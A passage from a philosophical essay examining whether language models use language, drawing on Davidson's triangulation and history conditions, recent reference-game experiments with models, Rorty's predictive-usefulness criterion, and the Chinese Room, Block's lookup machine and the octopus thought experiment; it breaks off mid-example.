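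The philosopher David Lewis took up radical interpretation without accepting Davidson's limits on the evidence. As Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about a system, including its internal mechanisms. Davidson's argument does not rule out using mechanisms as clues, but it counts against trying to work out what a network's words mean from its weights without also asking what in the world those words are responses to.

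### Two creatures and one dog

Davidson's requirement of causal dealings raises the further problem of why a word is about one of its causes and not the others. When a dog walks past and a small child says "dog", the word is about the dog, but its causes also include the light reflected from the dog, the pattern on the child's retina, and even the dog's mother.

Davidson's answer is triangulation, which requires a second creature. The child's mother also responds to the dog, but not to anything on the child's retina, so the dog is the common cause of their responses. Mother and child also respond to each other, since she smiles or corrects him and he notices. These three connections form the triangle and make room for mistakes. If a child alone on an island said "dog" at a fox, we could equally well say that he was mistaken or that his word covered foxes. A child whose mother is there to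 shake her head at the fox can learn that he was wrong.

Davidson thought triangulation was necessary for thought but not sufficient, since animals without language can respond to each other and to the same prey. Philosophers still dispute whether triangulation shows that language and thought must be social. In *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, Verheggen (2020) defends that conclusion against Ludwig's doubts.

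### Four kinds of system

Language models now differ from one another in the respects Davidson cared about, so the table applies his requirements separately to a model trained only on text, a model trained on text and images, an agent that acts on files and websites, and a robot with a language model inside it.

| Requirement | Text-only model | Model trained on images | Agent acting in software | Robot run by a language model |
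|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many connected beliefs and desires | Wide-ranging, connected answers; little sign of desires | Much the same | Also works towards goals over many steps | Depends on the language model |
| Learning | Vast in training, temporary in conversation | The same | The same, with trial and error where training includes it | From its own actions only in some designs |
| Responding to things the interpreter can observe | Text only | Pictures | Files, programs, web pages | Objects in the room |
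| Triangulation | Only over text | Over pictures | Over shared files and pages | Over physical objects |
| History of its own dealings | With text | With pictures of things | With software | With objects, if training included them |

Current models easily handle the Flight 19 example. They can explain what a flight is, say where Turin is, and work out which day comes three days after Tuesday. If their answers express beliefs at all, those beliefs have as rich a supporting network of other beliefs as Davidson could have asked for. Desires are harder to judge. An agent may work on a program for hours, but Davidson would also want to know whether it has competing aims and whether repeated failure changes what it pursues.

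Models meet the history condition better for some words than for others. A software agent has opened files, run programs and read error messages. If engineers rewarded it in training for programs that worked, its weights depend partly on what those programs did. The interpreter can also open the same file and check what the agent reports about it. The agent therefore has a better claim to mean file by "file" than dog by "dog". Even a text-only model has dealt with sentences, which gives it some claim to mean sentence by "sentence". Davidson did not consider cases like these. He might have replied that a model can't understand a few words about software without understanding many others, because understanding what a file is for requires beliefs about people and their work.

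Pictures fall in between. A photograph connects the model causally with the dog that stood in front of the camera, but the model can't call the dog and see whether it comes. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) shows why adding a robot body is not enough by itself. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions, and other components carry them out. Nobody trains the language model on the results, so whether an action succeeds or fails makes no difference to it. For RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA (2024), by contrast, engineers took models already trained on text and images and trained them further to turn camera images and instructions into successful movements. A robot of that kind has at least the beginnings of a history of interacting with the things it picks up.

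### Baskets, dogs and tangrams

Several experiments from 2026 test how well models respond to things that someone else can see too. In each, a director describes one of a set of pictures, and a matcher, who cannot see the director's screen, tries to pick it out. The researchers mostly choose pictures without obvious names, such as similar baskets or tangrams (figures made from a few geometric shapes). People usually begin with long descriptions and end with a short name that both understand.

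Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, had 89 pairs match 12 baskets in each of four rounds, typing as much as they liked. The pairs were two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or one of each. Human pairs improved from 80% correct to over 90% and used fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for one basket. Pairs of models fell from 92% to 77%. They started with about three times as many words as people and did not use fewer in later rounds. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets and a person matched them, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 points a round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or added new details to a description that had already worked.

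Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of an ability to build common ground. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because they had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick. In a follow-up with reasoning set to high, two copies of the model got every basket right in the fourth round. They ran each follow-up at most twice, so the result doesn't establish that reasoning solves the problem, but it makes their general conclusion doubtful.

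*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a quite different result from a similar game, using GPT-5 with a low level of reasoning. The partners took turns as director over 50 rounds, covering the same ten tangrams five times, and both saw the correct figure after each round. Pairs of models rose from 56% correct to 99%, while human pairs rose from 81% to 93%. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. They may have done worse partly because people mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater", whereas the model tended to describe shapes and angles.

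Directors generally stayed closer to an earlier description of a figure if it had led the matcher to the right choice. When GPT-5 directed a person, however, its wording did not detectably depend on whether the person had chosen correctly. This bears directly on triangulation, because the model was responding to the figure but not to its partner's response. Jones and colleagues changed this simply by instructing the model to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. It then kept closer to descriptions that had worked. Mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs, so style did not explain the whole difference.

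Two copies of one model may describe a figure in the same words without having learned anything from each other, because each would have used those words anyway. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by combining rounds from two different pairs, who had described the same tangram at about the same stage of the game, into an artificial pair whose members had never met. Among people, real partners shared more wording than artificial partners did, and the difference grew over time. Among 45 pairs of GPT-5 models, real and artificial partners shared the same amount of wording. The models succeeded in 95% of rounds, but their shared wording was no evidence that they had adapted to each other.

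Jones and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about their own pairs of models. They argue that copies that merely thought alike would not have started at 56%. Both groups may be right, because the models in Wang and colleagues' game could already do the task by writing long descriptions, so they had little need to adapt.

The matcher has to notice when it doesn't yet know which thing the other person means. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight models as matchers on pictures of dogs, baskets and tangrams, with GPT-5.4 as the director. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 87.5% of the time when it got a full description and couldn't ask questions. It did about as well, at 89%, when it got one uninformative detail and could ask questions. When it got no description and only yes-or-no answers to its questions, its accuracy fell to 56.7%. The best model in that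 version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 59.7%. No people played that version, so some of the drop may be due to the game's difficulty.

Where Wang and Rambow could compare Gemini with people, it finished 6.8 points behind. The standard was high because the researchers had kept only dialogues in which the human pairs did well. The models were less impressive at handling mistakes, and revised an earlier choice in fewer than 2% of cases. GPT-5.4 made six revisions, but none corrected a mistake and it became more confident.

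So some models can pick out things in a shared scene almost as well as people, but they adjust less reliably to a human partner. That weakness may not last. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for being understood and for being brief, and it began to form short names that human listeners could follow. All the models in these games are also older than GPT-6 Astra.

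The games cannot test the history condition, because a computer with a newly installed, perfect basket detector could win every round without the required history.

### Can other people's dogs count?

A text-only model has never met a dog, but many of the people who wrote its training text had. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) expresses this in terms of probability. It treats each sentence m as a sample from a distribution that depends on what the members of a society have perceived (x) and done (a):

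m ~ q(m | x, a)

On this view, a model that learns to predict the sentences is also learning, indirectly, about the experiences behind them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's words can refer to things even if the model is only indirectly connected to them. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière think an LLM is one more link in such a chain. A causal connection alone isn't enough, they say, because every effect carries information about its cause and most effects don't mean anything. Something inside the model must also have the function of carrying that information. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts survived through evolution by pumping blood, which kept animals alive. Similarly, an internal state of a model could acquire the function of tracking a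 fact if training kept that state because it tracked the fact.

They think this happens when engineers train a model on human rankings and the raters prefer true answers. More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict text can have the same effect in narrow domains, such as board games. Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a fairly minor stage of training determined whether a model's outputs mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether an output means anything is a separate question from how impressive it is.

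A more serious difficulty is that raters reward answers they believe. If they share a popular misconception, training favours it, so the model's internal states may have the function of tracking the raters' opinions. Rewarding a software agent when its program runs avoids this problem, because whether the program runs does not depend on anyone's opinion.

The same account implies that adding pictures to a model's training does not automatically help it refer to things. CLIP, an image model from 2021, learned to match photographs with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it refers to anything, because matching was the only standard of success in its training. They also state that reference is not understanding, so even if they are right about LLMs, they have not shown that an LLM means anything by what it says.

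Their comparison with uranium also leaves out Davidson's condition that some words can connect to the world indirectly only if the basic ones connect directly. People who learn about uranium from others already have words like "metal" and "heavy", which they learned from things they could see and lift. For a text-only model, every word about dogs, metal or rain depends on someone else's experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge this difference between LLMs and people but do not think it prevents LLMs' words from referring. The dispute is therefore about whether a speaker can rely on others for all of its connections with the world outside text, or only for some of them.

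Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that borrowing can't work at all, because of what he calls an ambiguity barrier. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language pairs each word with one concept, and a community's way of life makes some words more likely than others in a given context.
2. Two communities could live in such different worlds that they had no concepts in common, say people and intelligent ants.
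3. They could nevertheless have the same number of concepts, and their words could follow one another with almost the same probabilities.
4. Since the choice of sounds is arbitrary, they could also use the same words.
5. A model that learned only those probabilities would have no way to tell whether a word stood for a human concept or an ant one.

This is partly right, as the notation above shows. The model learns how probable each sentence is overall, written p(m), which averages over everything people perceived and did. Different experiences, combined with different ways of putting them into words, can produce the same p(m). The example of the reshuffled city and country names showed the same thing on a small scale, without relying on the remarkable coincidence that Nissani needs in the third step.

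But Nissani's conclusion that the model's words have no connection with any concepts does not follow. The man who grew up among cogs can't tell them from dogs either, yet Davidson held that his word "dog" was about cogs, because he had learned to use it around cogs. In the same way, a model's training text came from people and not from ants, even if the model could never distinguish the two cases. Nissani's argument counts against the view that patterns in text are enough to give words a subject, but not against the view that words get their subject from where the text came from. It also applies only to models that learn from text alone.

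### Swampman and the brain in a vat

Davidson accepted that, if a speaker's past matters this much, two physically identical objects could differ in what they mean. In an example he first used in 1987, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of him, which philosophers call Swampman. It seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because it had never dealt with any of the things it seemed to talk about. He thought its strange origin was irrelevant.

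The philosophers Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig have pointed out that this fits badly with radical interpretation, which makes no use of the speaker's past. An interpreter who followed Swampman for a week could match his words with the weather as well as she matched Kurt's. By then, however, he would have been in contact with rain for a week, and Davidson allowed that an observer can watch a history build up. The conflict is clearest just after the lightning strikes, when Swampman is already easy to interpret but has no past.

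Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a "Swamp LLM" whose random initial weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. They conclude that its words would not refer to anything, although even a little further training could begin to change that. In a second case, a model trained only to predict text happens to end up with the same weights as a model that people have also trained with rankings. Its words would refer only as far as the prediction training allowed. No test of their outputs could distinguish these two models from their normally trained counterparts. Unlike Swampman, real LLMs have a long history of training on what people wrote, and the question is whether it is the right kind of history.

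Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, thinks Davidson drew too strong a conclusion from the history condition. He agrees that Turing was wrong to treat the right behaviour as enough for thought, and that a machine which had never had any connection with Socrates could not think about Socrates. But he argues that such gaps in a machine's history take away particular concepts but leave its ability to think intact. A brain kept alive in a vat could not think about Socrates or water, yet it could still dream, which is a kind of thinking, and a duplicate of Einstein's brain kept this way would not be stupid.

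Davidson's defenders could reply that the gaps would spread, since a dream about a four-legged creature uses the concepts of a leg and a creature, and those also come from dealings with things. Kuczynski answers that one only needs to know what legs do to have the concept of a leg. He adds that a brain in a vat would know as much mathematics as its twin in a body. If nobody could grasp any proposition without causal dealings with the world, he would rather stop defining intelligence by the grasp of propositions than call that brain unintelligent.

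Kuczynski's use of a brain in a vat makes his case look easier to make than it is. We readily believe that such a brain could think because we know that human brains do, but we don't know this about computers. Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. He also supposes that his artificial speaker, Robo-John, came together by chance in a sandstorm, so that no designer's knowledge is involved. We can't exclude human knowledge in the case of an LLM, because its use of "Socrates", like ours, comes from people who had read about him.

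His objection weakens the step from "this machine has never dealt with dogs" to "this machine means nothing". A text-only model might fail to mean dog by "dog" and still mean something by "seven", "because" or "sentence". Davidson would resist this division, because he thought that having any one thought requires having many others. But most human thoughts about numbers don't depend on dogs, and he never said how many of those other thoughts a thinker could lose.

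## Rorty's criterion of usefulness in prediction

The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) admired Davidson's account of conversation and drew from it a much easier test than Davidson's. According to Rorty, when we call an organism or a machine a language user, we are just saying that we can predict and control it better if we pair "the marks and noises it makes" with our own. He made this claim in a 1986 London Review of Books essay, *The Contingency of Language*, and again in chapter 1 of *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). In the book, he likewise says that to say something has a mind is just to say that, for some purposes, it is useful to think of it as having beliefs and desires.

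The word "just" means that nothing further is required. If reading a system's output as English helps us predict its behaviour, the system uses language, whatever it is made of and however it came to produce the words.

### From the passing theory to a tool for prediction

Rorty wanted to get rid of the idea that language is a medium between the mind and the world. The traditional picture places the self's beliefs and desires between the self and reality, where they represent reality or express the self. Many philosophers had come to call this medium "language" instead of "mind", because it seemed easier to explain how creatures came to use language than how they became conscious. Rorty thought this changed little, because people could still ask whether the medium connected the self with reality or separated them, and whether a given language was adequate to the world.

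Rorty found a way out in the passing theory, Davidson's term for the interpretation a hearer settles on for one speaker on one occasion. Rorty imagines parachuting into an exotic culture and meeting one of its members. Each guesses what the other will do next, including what noises they will make, and keeps correcting the guesses to allow for mumbles, metaphors and strokes of genius. Once their expectations roughly coincide, they speak the same language. Rorty writes that they are coping with each other as they might cope with mangoes or boa constrictors. The story does not require language to be a third thing that both of them possess and that stands between them and the world.

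If there is no such thing as a language to possess, calling someone a language user can't mean that she possesses one. Rorty suggests that "mind" and "language" are more like flags, which signal that a certain vocabulary will be useful for dealing with something. He does not try to define beliefs in terms of behaviour. He also declines to argue against the older picture, because he would have to use its vocabulary, and his argument would always look confused by its standards. Instead, he recommends another way of talking and invites readers to try it. His criterion is therefore a proposal about how to use the term "language user", and he offers no proof to anyone who thinks the term means more.

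Davidson partly agreed with Rorty. He had written that his account leaves no boundary between knowing a language and being able to find one's way about in the world. But Davidson's interpreter looks for the conditions under which a speaker's sentences are true. Mrs Malaprop's hearers, for example, want to know what she meant as well as what sounds she will make next. Rydenfelt (2026) explains in *Remnants of Representationalism* that Rorty questioned why Davidson gave truth this special place when he could have treated a theory of truth conditions as one more way of predicting what speakers do.

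Rorty compared his view with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined an intentional system as something whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. His example was a chess computer. A human opponent could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but usually does best by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. Rorty's criterion for language users applies the same reasoning to words, so a machine that moves chess pieces and never produces words could be an intentional system without being a language user. Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that an observer who ignores the patterns useful for prediction misses something that is there, but Rorty denied that any pattern was more real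 than another.

### A thermostat, a telephone menu and an agent

Almost any description of a system can be used to predict something, so applying the criterion means comparing descriptions. Suppose an observer has ten minutes each time to predict a system's next act. She makes 100 predictions using the system's physical state, 100 using a simple rule, and 100 using the meaning of the words that go in and come out. The numbers of correct predictions in this table are invented.

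| System | Physical state | Simple rule | Meaning of the words | Advantage of meaning over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Telephone menu | 2 | 99 | 90 | −9 |
| LLM agent asked to move a meeting | 2 | 35 | 85 | +50 |

The thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools to 66°F and off when it warms to 70°F. To attribute meaning to the thermostat, the observer has to treat its click as a remark such as "It's too cold in here". This works, but only because she chose the remark to fit the rule, and she learns nothing from it that she didn't already know from the rule.

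The telephone menu plays a recording that offers the caller billing, repairs, sales or an operator. Its physical state is electrical activity spread over a company's servers, which nobody could work through in ten minutes. An engineer with the flow chart knows what each key will do. Someone who only listens to the recording can predict this nearly as well, but will be wrong where the company has changed the options without updating the recording.

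The agent has access to a calendar and an email account, and a user types "Move Thursday's meeting with Priya to next week, but not Monday". A rule such as "after the words 'move' and 'meeting', open the calendar" often predicts the agent's first act correctly, but very little after that. An observer who understands the request expects the agent to find the meeting, compare two people's free hours from Tuesday to Friday, and send a new invitation. If Priya is away all week, the observer expects a question instead. She predicts the same acts if the user types "Priya can't do Thursday, so find us another day next week, anything but Monday", which contains neither "move" nor "meeting". Someone relying on rules would need a new one for each rewording, because the rewordings have little in common except what they ask for.

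The low figure for the agent's physical state assumes that the observer can't run a copy of the agent. Engineers who ran the same network with the same settings could predict its next output almost exactly, and better than anyone who only read the request. But the copy's output would be more text, such as a draft message to Priya, and the engineers would still have to read it as English to know what was about to happen to the meeting.

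Understanding what a question means is not always the best way to predict a chatbot's answer. Early chatbots often miscounted the letters in a word. Someone who knew that these chatbots received text as tokens, not letters, could predict this mistake better than someone who only understood the question.

This comparison makes language use a matter of degree. A system is more of a language user the more the pairing improves prediction over the best alternative, and the wider the range of sentences for which it does so. If a caller says "My bill went to my old address", the menu repeats its options, whereas the agent can handle many requests that nobody listed in advance. Rorty's criterion also covers control, where the agent's advantage is just as clear. A user who doesn't want the agent to write to Priya too soon can add "check with me before you send anything" without knowing anything about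 the agent's weights.

### Van Dijk and colleagues on chatbots

In *Large Language Models* (2023), van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues use Rorty and Dennett to defend the everyday habit of saying that a chatbot knows or wants something. They begin with a person running towards a bus stop. If we suppose that she wants to catch the bus, we can make sense of her running and expect her to wave to the driver, even though we know nothing about the state of her nerves and muscles. Nobody can observe the desire itself, but they think the usefulness of supposing it is all the justification we need.

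They argue that the same is true of LLMs. By treating a model as though it knew things, users can word requests briefly, explain errors ("The system confuses X for Y"), decide what to type next and judge how much to rely on an answer. The argument isn't meant to cover every complicated machine, since engineers landing a rover on Mars do better with physical models.

Different communities may also want different things from a description. Scientists look for one that is simple, covers many cases and fits the theories they already accept. They may therefore avoid mental terms for LLMs, because research on people connects mental states with brain activity, and artificial networks are only loosely analogous to brains. On this view, a scientist who avoids saying that a model "believes" something need not disagree with a user who says it. Van Dijk (2025) repeats the argument almost unchanged in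 a doctoral thesis, *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*.

The examples are plausible, but van Dijk and colleagues did not measure how useful mental descriptions are or compare them with rival descriptions. At least one example needs testing, because asking a model "How strong is your belief that X?" helps a user only if the model is right more often when it expresses more confidence. Their argument is also mainly about mental states, whereas Rorty's criterion for a language user is about words. Someone can rely on the words of a recorded telephone menu without supposing that the menu has desires.

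### Whether the criterion is too broad

That caller is a problem for Rorty. Unlike the engineer, she has never seen the flow chart, so without the words she would have to guess which of four keys led to billing. She would predict correctly about 25 times in 100, compared with about 90 when she uses the words. The pairing is extremely useful to her, so by Rorty's criterion the menu seems to be a language user, although it only plays recordings.

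An old barometer with "RAIN" and "FAIR" on its dial is easier to exclude. Rorty's criterion concerns predicting the system's own behaviour, and reading those words as English helps someone predict the weather but not the barometer. The menu can't be excluded in this way because its words describe what it will do next.

Bennett proposes a stricter standard in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. We can say that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but a single physical account, about a switch that closes at 66 and opens at 70, covers the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett argues that in such cases the physical account should prevail and the talk of goals is false. Under his unity condition, genuine beliefs and goals must bring together behaviour that no single physical account does. By a similar standard, the menu fails because one flow chart covers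 everything it does. The agent has a good claim to pass because the two requests about Priya share a meaning but no simple rule covers both.

Rorty could not call the talk of goals false in Bennett's sense. He could say only that it isn't useful for an engineer to talk that way. He could therefore answer that the menu uses language, in a very thin sense, for a first-time caller but not for the engineer. This answer is consistent, but it conflicts with the ordinary assumption that whether something uses language does not depend on who is listening.

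### Whether usefulness is a fact about the system

A description is always useful to someone, for some purpose, but that doesn't make its usefulness a matter of choice. Whether a ladder is long enough depends on the job, but once we know the job, it depends only on the ladder's length. Similarly, once we say what an observer knows and wants to predict, an experiment can show whether the pairing helps her. The result depends partly on the system, since the agent's acts vary with the meaning of what people type, while the thermostat's don't vary with the meaning of anything.

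Dennett raised a harder case in *True Believers* (1981), where he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would have no use for pairing our noises with theirs, so a criterion based on usefulness seems to imply that, for the Martians, humans do not use language. Dennett replied that the Martians could foresee every finger movement of a man ordering shares from his broker, but would miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

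Rorty could not give that reply, because it treats the pattern as real whether or not anyone finds it useful. In a 2000 essay that Rydenfelt quotes, Rorty held that the patterns we pick out by talking about positrons are no more real than those the Greeks picked out by talking about Zeus, and that they differ only in how useful they are for human happiness.

Rydenfelt objects that this separates usefulness from evidence too sharply. Rorty wanted people to choose a vocabulary for its usefulness and to test particular claims within it by evidence. But Rydenfelt argues that talk of Zeus is less useful mainly because it is worse at helping people deal with what they experience, and that this is a failure on the evidence. Rydenfelt appeals to Quine, who thought that people had posited both physical objects and Homer's gods, and that physical objects had worked better.

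If Rydenfelt is right, the criterion is more objective than Rorty made it sound. When the same pairing keeps working for many observers with different purposes, its success is good evidence of how the system's behaviour is organised. Whether it is also evidence that the system means something by its words depends on whether meaning something involves more than behaving in that organised way.

### Ramberg's objection and Rorty's concession

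In a 2000 paper, *Post-ontological Philosophy of Mind*, the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg objected that interpreting a speaker means holding her to norms as well as predicting her behaviour. According to Rydenfelt, Ramberg's central point was that when we describe people as using language, we describe them as able to make mistakes, and therefore as knowing some truths.

Kurt, the German speaker whose window a garden sprinkler sometimes wets, illustrates the difference. An observer who only wanted to predict his behaviour could use two rules: he says "Es regnet" whenever he sees drops on the glass, and he takes it back when someone shows him the sprinkler. With these rules she could predict everything he did without implying that he had ever been wrong. An interpreter would say that he was wrong when the drops came from the sprinkler, because he meant that it was raining and it wasn't. She is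 judging his words by a standard that he accepts and can fail to meet.

Ramberg added that describing is itself an activity with standards. The observer who predicts Kurt counts as describing him only if other people can see her as someone who gets things right or wrong. Ramberg also had a political reason for keeping this way of talking about people, which he thought protected them from others who would manage them like objects.

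In his reply, Rorty agreed that "We cannot stop prescribing, and just describe", since describing requires a community whose members hold one another to rules. He still thought he had been right to reject the definition of truth as accurate representation of reality, but he admitted that he should not have gone on to deny that true statements get things right. Penelas (2026), in *The Irruption of Words and the Voice of the Dead*, notes that Ramberg used Davidson's idea of triangulation to persuade him of this.

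This was a large step for Rorty. Robert Brandom explains in *Vocabularies of Pragmatism* that Rorty had accepted that the world causes our beliefs but denied that it can make them correct or incorrect, because he thought norms existed only within people's social practices. Rorty still held that what people talk about depends on what is useful for them to talk about, and that the search for truth is not distinct from the search for happiness.

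It is less clear how the concession affects Rorty's 1989 criterion. He may have meant only that the people who apply it must hold one another to norms, in which case a machine could still qualify as a language user solely because treating it as one helps people predict its behaviour. Ramberg's argument supports a stricter conclusion, that calling anything a language user, including a machine, means treating it as able to get things right and wrong. Rorty also distinguished having a mind from being a person, and he regarded personhood as a moral matter. He could therefore have said that an LLM has a mind, in his undemanding sense, without being a person.

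### Adjusting to norms and answering for what one says

People routinely correct LLMs, so they already treat them as able to get things wrong. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) considers how much such corrections show. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, receives an answer about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and explains that the question was about Paris, Texas. The model apologises and describes the Texan town instead. Leighton calls this norm-sensitivity, the ability to follow norms and adjust after breaking them, and counts it as real participation in language.

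Norm-responsibility is more demanding, because a speaker must recognise her statements as her own commitments, admit when they conflict with the evidence, be able to defend them with reasons, and bear the consequences if they are false. Leighton argues that LLMs meet none of these requirements. If a user corrects a model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia, it apologises and names Canberra, but it may name Sydney again in the next conversation. Leighton thinks that neither written reasoning nor a memory store helps, because a model can reason its way to opposite conclusions in two conversations without any pressure to reconcile them, and retrieving an old statement is not the same as standing by it.

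The Canberra example is weaker than it looks, because a person with severe amnesia might also repeat a mistake the day after a sincere apology, and an agent that writes the correction in its notes might get the answer right next time. Leighton would reply that the agent is merely retrieving a note, but it is hard to see what standing by a statement could be beyond reliably defending, revising or retracting it. A tester could examine some of this by arranging for two of an agent's reports, written weeks apart, to contradict each other, and then seeing whether the agent notices and resolves the contradiction without a prompt. Leighton reports no such test. The paper also treats the lack of responsibility as part of the conceptual difference between a tool and an agent, which better training could not remove, yet it limits its claims to current kinds of model. If that limit is serious, a different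 kind of model might have the responsibility that current ones lack.

The point about consequences is stronger. When an agent moves the wrong meeting, its user apologises to Priya and perhaps complains to the company that sells the agent. Leighton accordingly assigns responsibility for what models say to their developers, the organisations that deploy them and their users. So LLMs meet the stricter version of Rorty's criterion if being held to norms means only that correction changes what a system does next, but they don't currently meet it if the system itself must answer for what it said.

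### The difference from Davidson

By Rorty's 1989 criterion, an LLM agent is a language user to a high degree, because taking its words to mean what ours mean predicts its actions much better than any other description most people could use. Davidson would not accept this as enough, because he also sets a condition on the speaker's history. If two agents behaved identically but only one had ever dealt with dogs, Rorty would have to judge both the same way, while Davidson could hold that only the one that had dealt with dogs meant dog by "dog".

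Davidson's interpreter also matches a speaker's sentences with conditions in the world, whereas Rorty's observer matches the speaker's marks and noises with her own. The reading on which a chatbot's "Paris" refers to Rome fitted the evidence from typed text as well as the ordinary reading did, but because of this difference it is not a problem for Rorty. His observer pairs the chatbot's "Paris" with her own "Paris" because no other pairing is as easy to use, and she has no further question about which city the chatbot means. It also does not matter to her that the pairing works because engineers trained the model on words like hers.

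Rorty's concession to Ramberg brought him closer to Davidson on truth, but it added no requirement about a speaker's past. If Davidson learned that a machine had no history of dealing with anything its words seemed to be about, he would deny that it meant anything by them. Rorty would change his verdict only if people found a better way to predict and control the machine than by taking its words to mean what their own words mean.

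## Whether behaviour can settle the question

By Rorty's criterion, behaviour settles whether something uses language. Davidson wanted more outward evidence than typed conversation provides. Other philosophers have argued that no behaviour could be enough, because a system might behave exactly as a language user does and still lack something that understanding or meaning requires. They disagree about whether it would lack the right inner process, contact with the things its words are about, or intentions.

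### The man in the room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside post questions in Chinese through a slot. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and posts them back. Chinese readers can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle's argument from this Chinese Room runs as follows:

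1. The man produces the right answers by following a program.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. A computer that follows the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
4. So following a program that produces the right answers is not enough for understanding Chinese.

If Searle is right, no conversation could show that a computer understands what it is saying. The best reply is that the man in his Chinese room is only one part of the system. He does the job of a processor, and the question is whether the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't know what any of the words meant. But the man may not be able to tell whether the system he has memorised understands Chinese. People can't report how their brains recognise a face, and no single neuron understands anything.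 The man's ignorance therefore doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, though this reply doesn't show that it does.

Searle's example also makes the process look much smaller than it would be for an LLM. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per token. A man who did one of these every second without stopping would need about 6,300 years to produce one token. We are confident that nothing in the room understands Chinese because we picture a clerk with a book, and that picture is a poor guide to a process of this size.

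### Stored conversations and a body run from Mars

The philosopher Ned Block described a much simpler process in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into, say, an hour. Each time an interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line, so it passes any test of up to an hour. Yet it only looks up replies, and the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. His argument, unlike Searle's, leaves open that another computer could produce the same replies intelligently.

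As a point of principle this is hard to deny, but nobody could build the machine. It needs a reply for everything the interrogator might have typed so far. If there are b sensible choices for each word, then after n words there are bⁿ possibilities. Suppose that b is only 4, which is a low estimate:

- After 133 words, about a minute of ordinary speech, there are 4¹³³ ≈ 10⁸⁰ possibilities, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.
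- After 2,000 words, a modest share of an hour's conversation, there are 4²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁰⁴.

Even with only two choices per word, Block's machine would run out of atoms to store conversations after 266 words. The programmers could save space by using one reply for many different histories. But the machine would then have to work out which differences matter, and that is the kind of processing Block meant to leave out.

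An LLM with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes. That is enough to store some passages word for word, and probably the answers to well-known riddles, but not a reply for every turn a long, unpredictable conversation could take. Behaviour in such conversations, together with the physical limits on storage, can therefore rule out the possibility that the LLM is only looking up stored answers. It doesn't show which of the many feasible processes produces the replies.

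In *Interpretivism*, Byrne discusses a 1983 example from Christopher Peacocke that extends beyond conversation to all behaviour. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do for every combination of past history and present stimulus, so the body behaves like a person in all circumstances. Peacocke held that the body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette". More outward evidence of the kind Davidson wanted would not reveal this, because the body could walk through the rain with an interpreter, point at dogs and build up a history of dealing with them.

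Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. Some of its appeal comes from the scheming Martians and the great distance, and neither matters. Byrne thinks our considered opinion of the body's mental life should be the same if the computer were the size of a brain and sat inside the skull. If it mattered whether the Martians could think, an observer would first have to find out whether they were themselves marionettes run from Venus, and whether the Venusians were run from Pluto. Without the Martians, the example is Block's machine with an even longer list, because it must cover every sight and touch as well as every word.

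Byrne also shows that someone can accept Peacocke's verdict and still hold that a good enough interpreter would get a creature's beliefs right, provided the interpreter knows what is inside the body. On this view behaviour is strong evidence, but a discovery about the mechanism could overturn it. Davidson and Dennett went further and thought the interpreter did not need to look inside the head.

### The octopus on the cable

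In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about systems that learn from text alone. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

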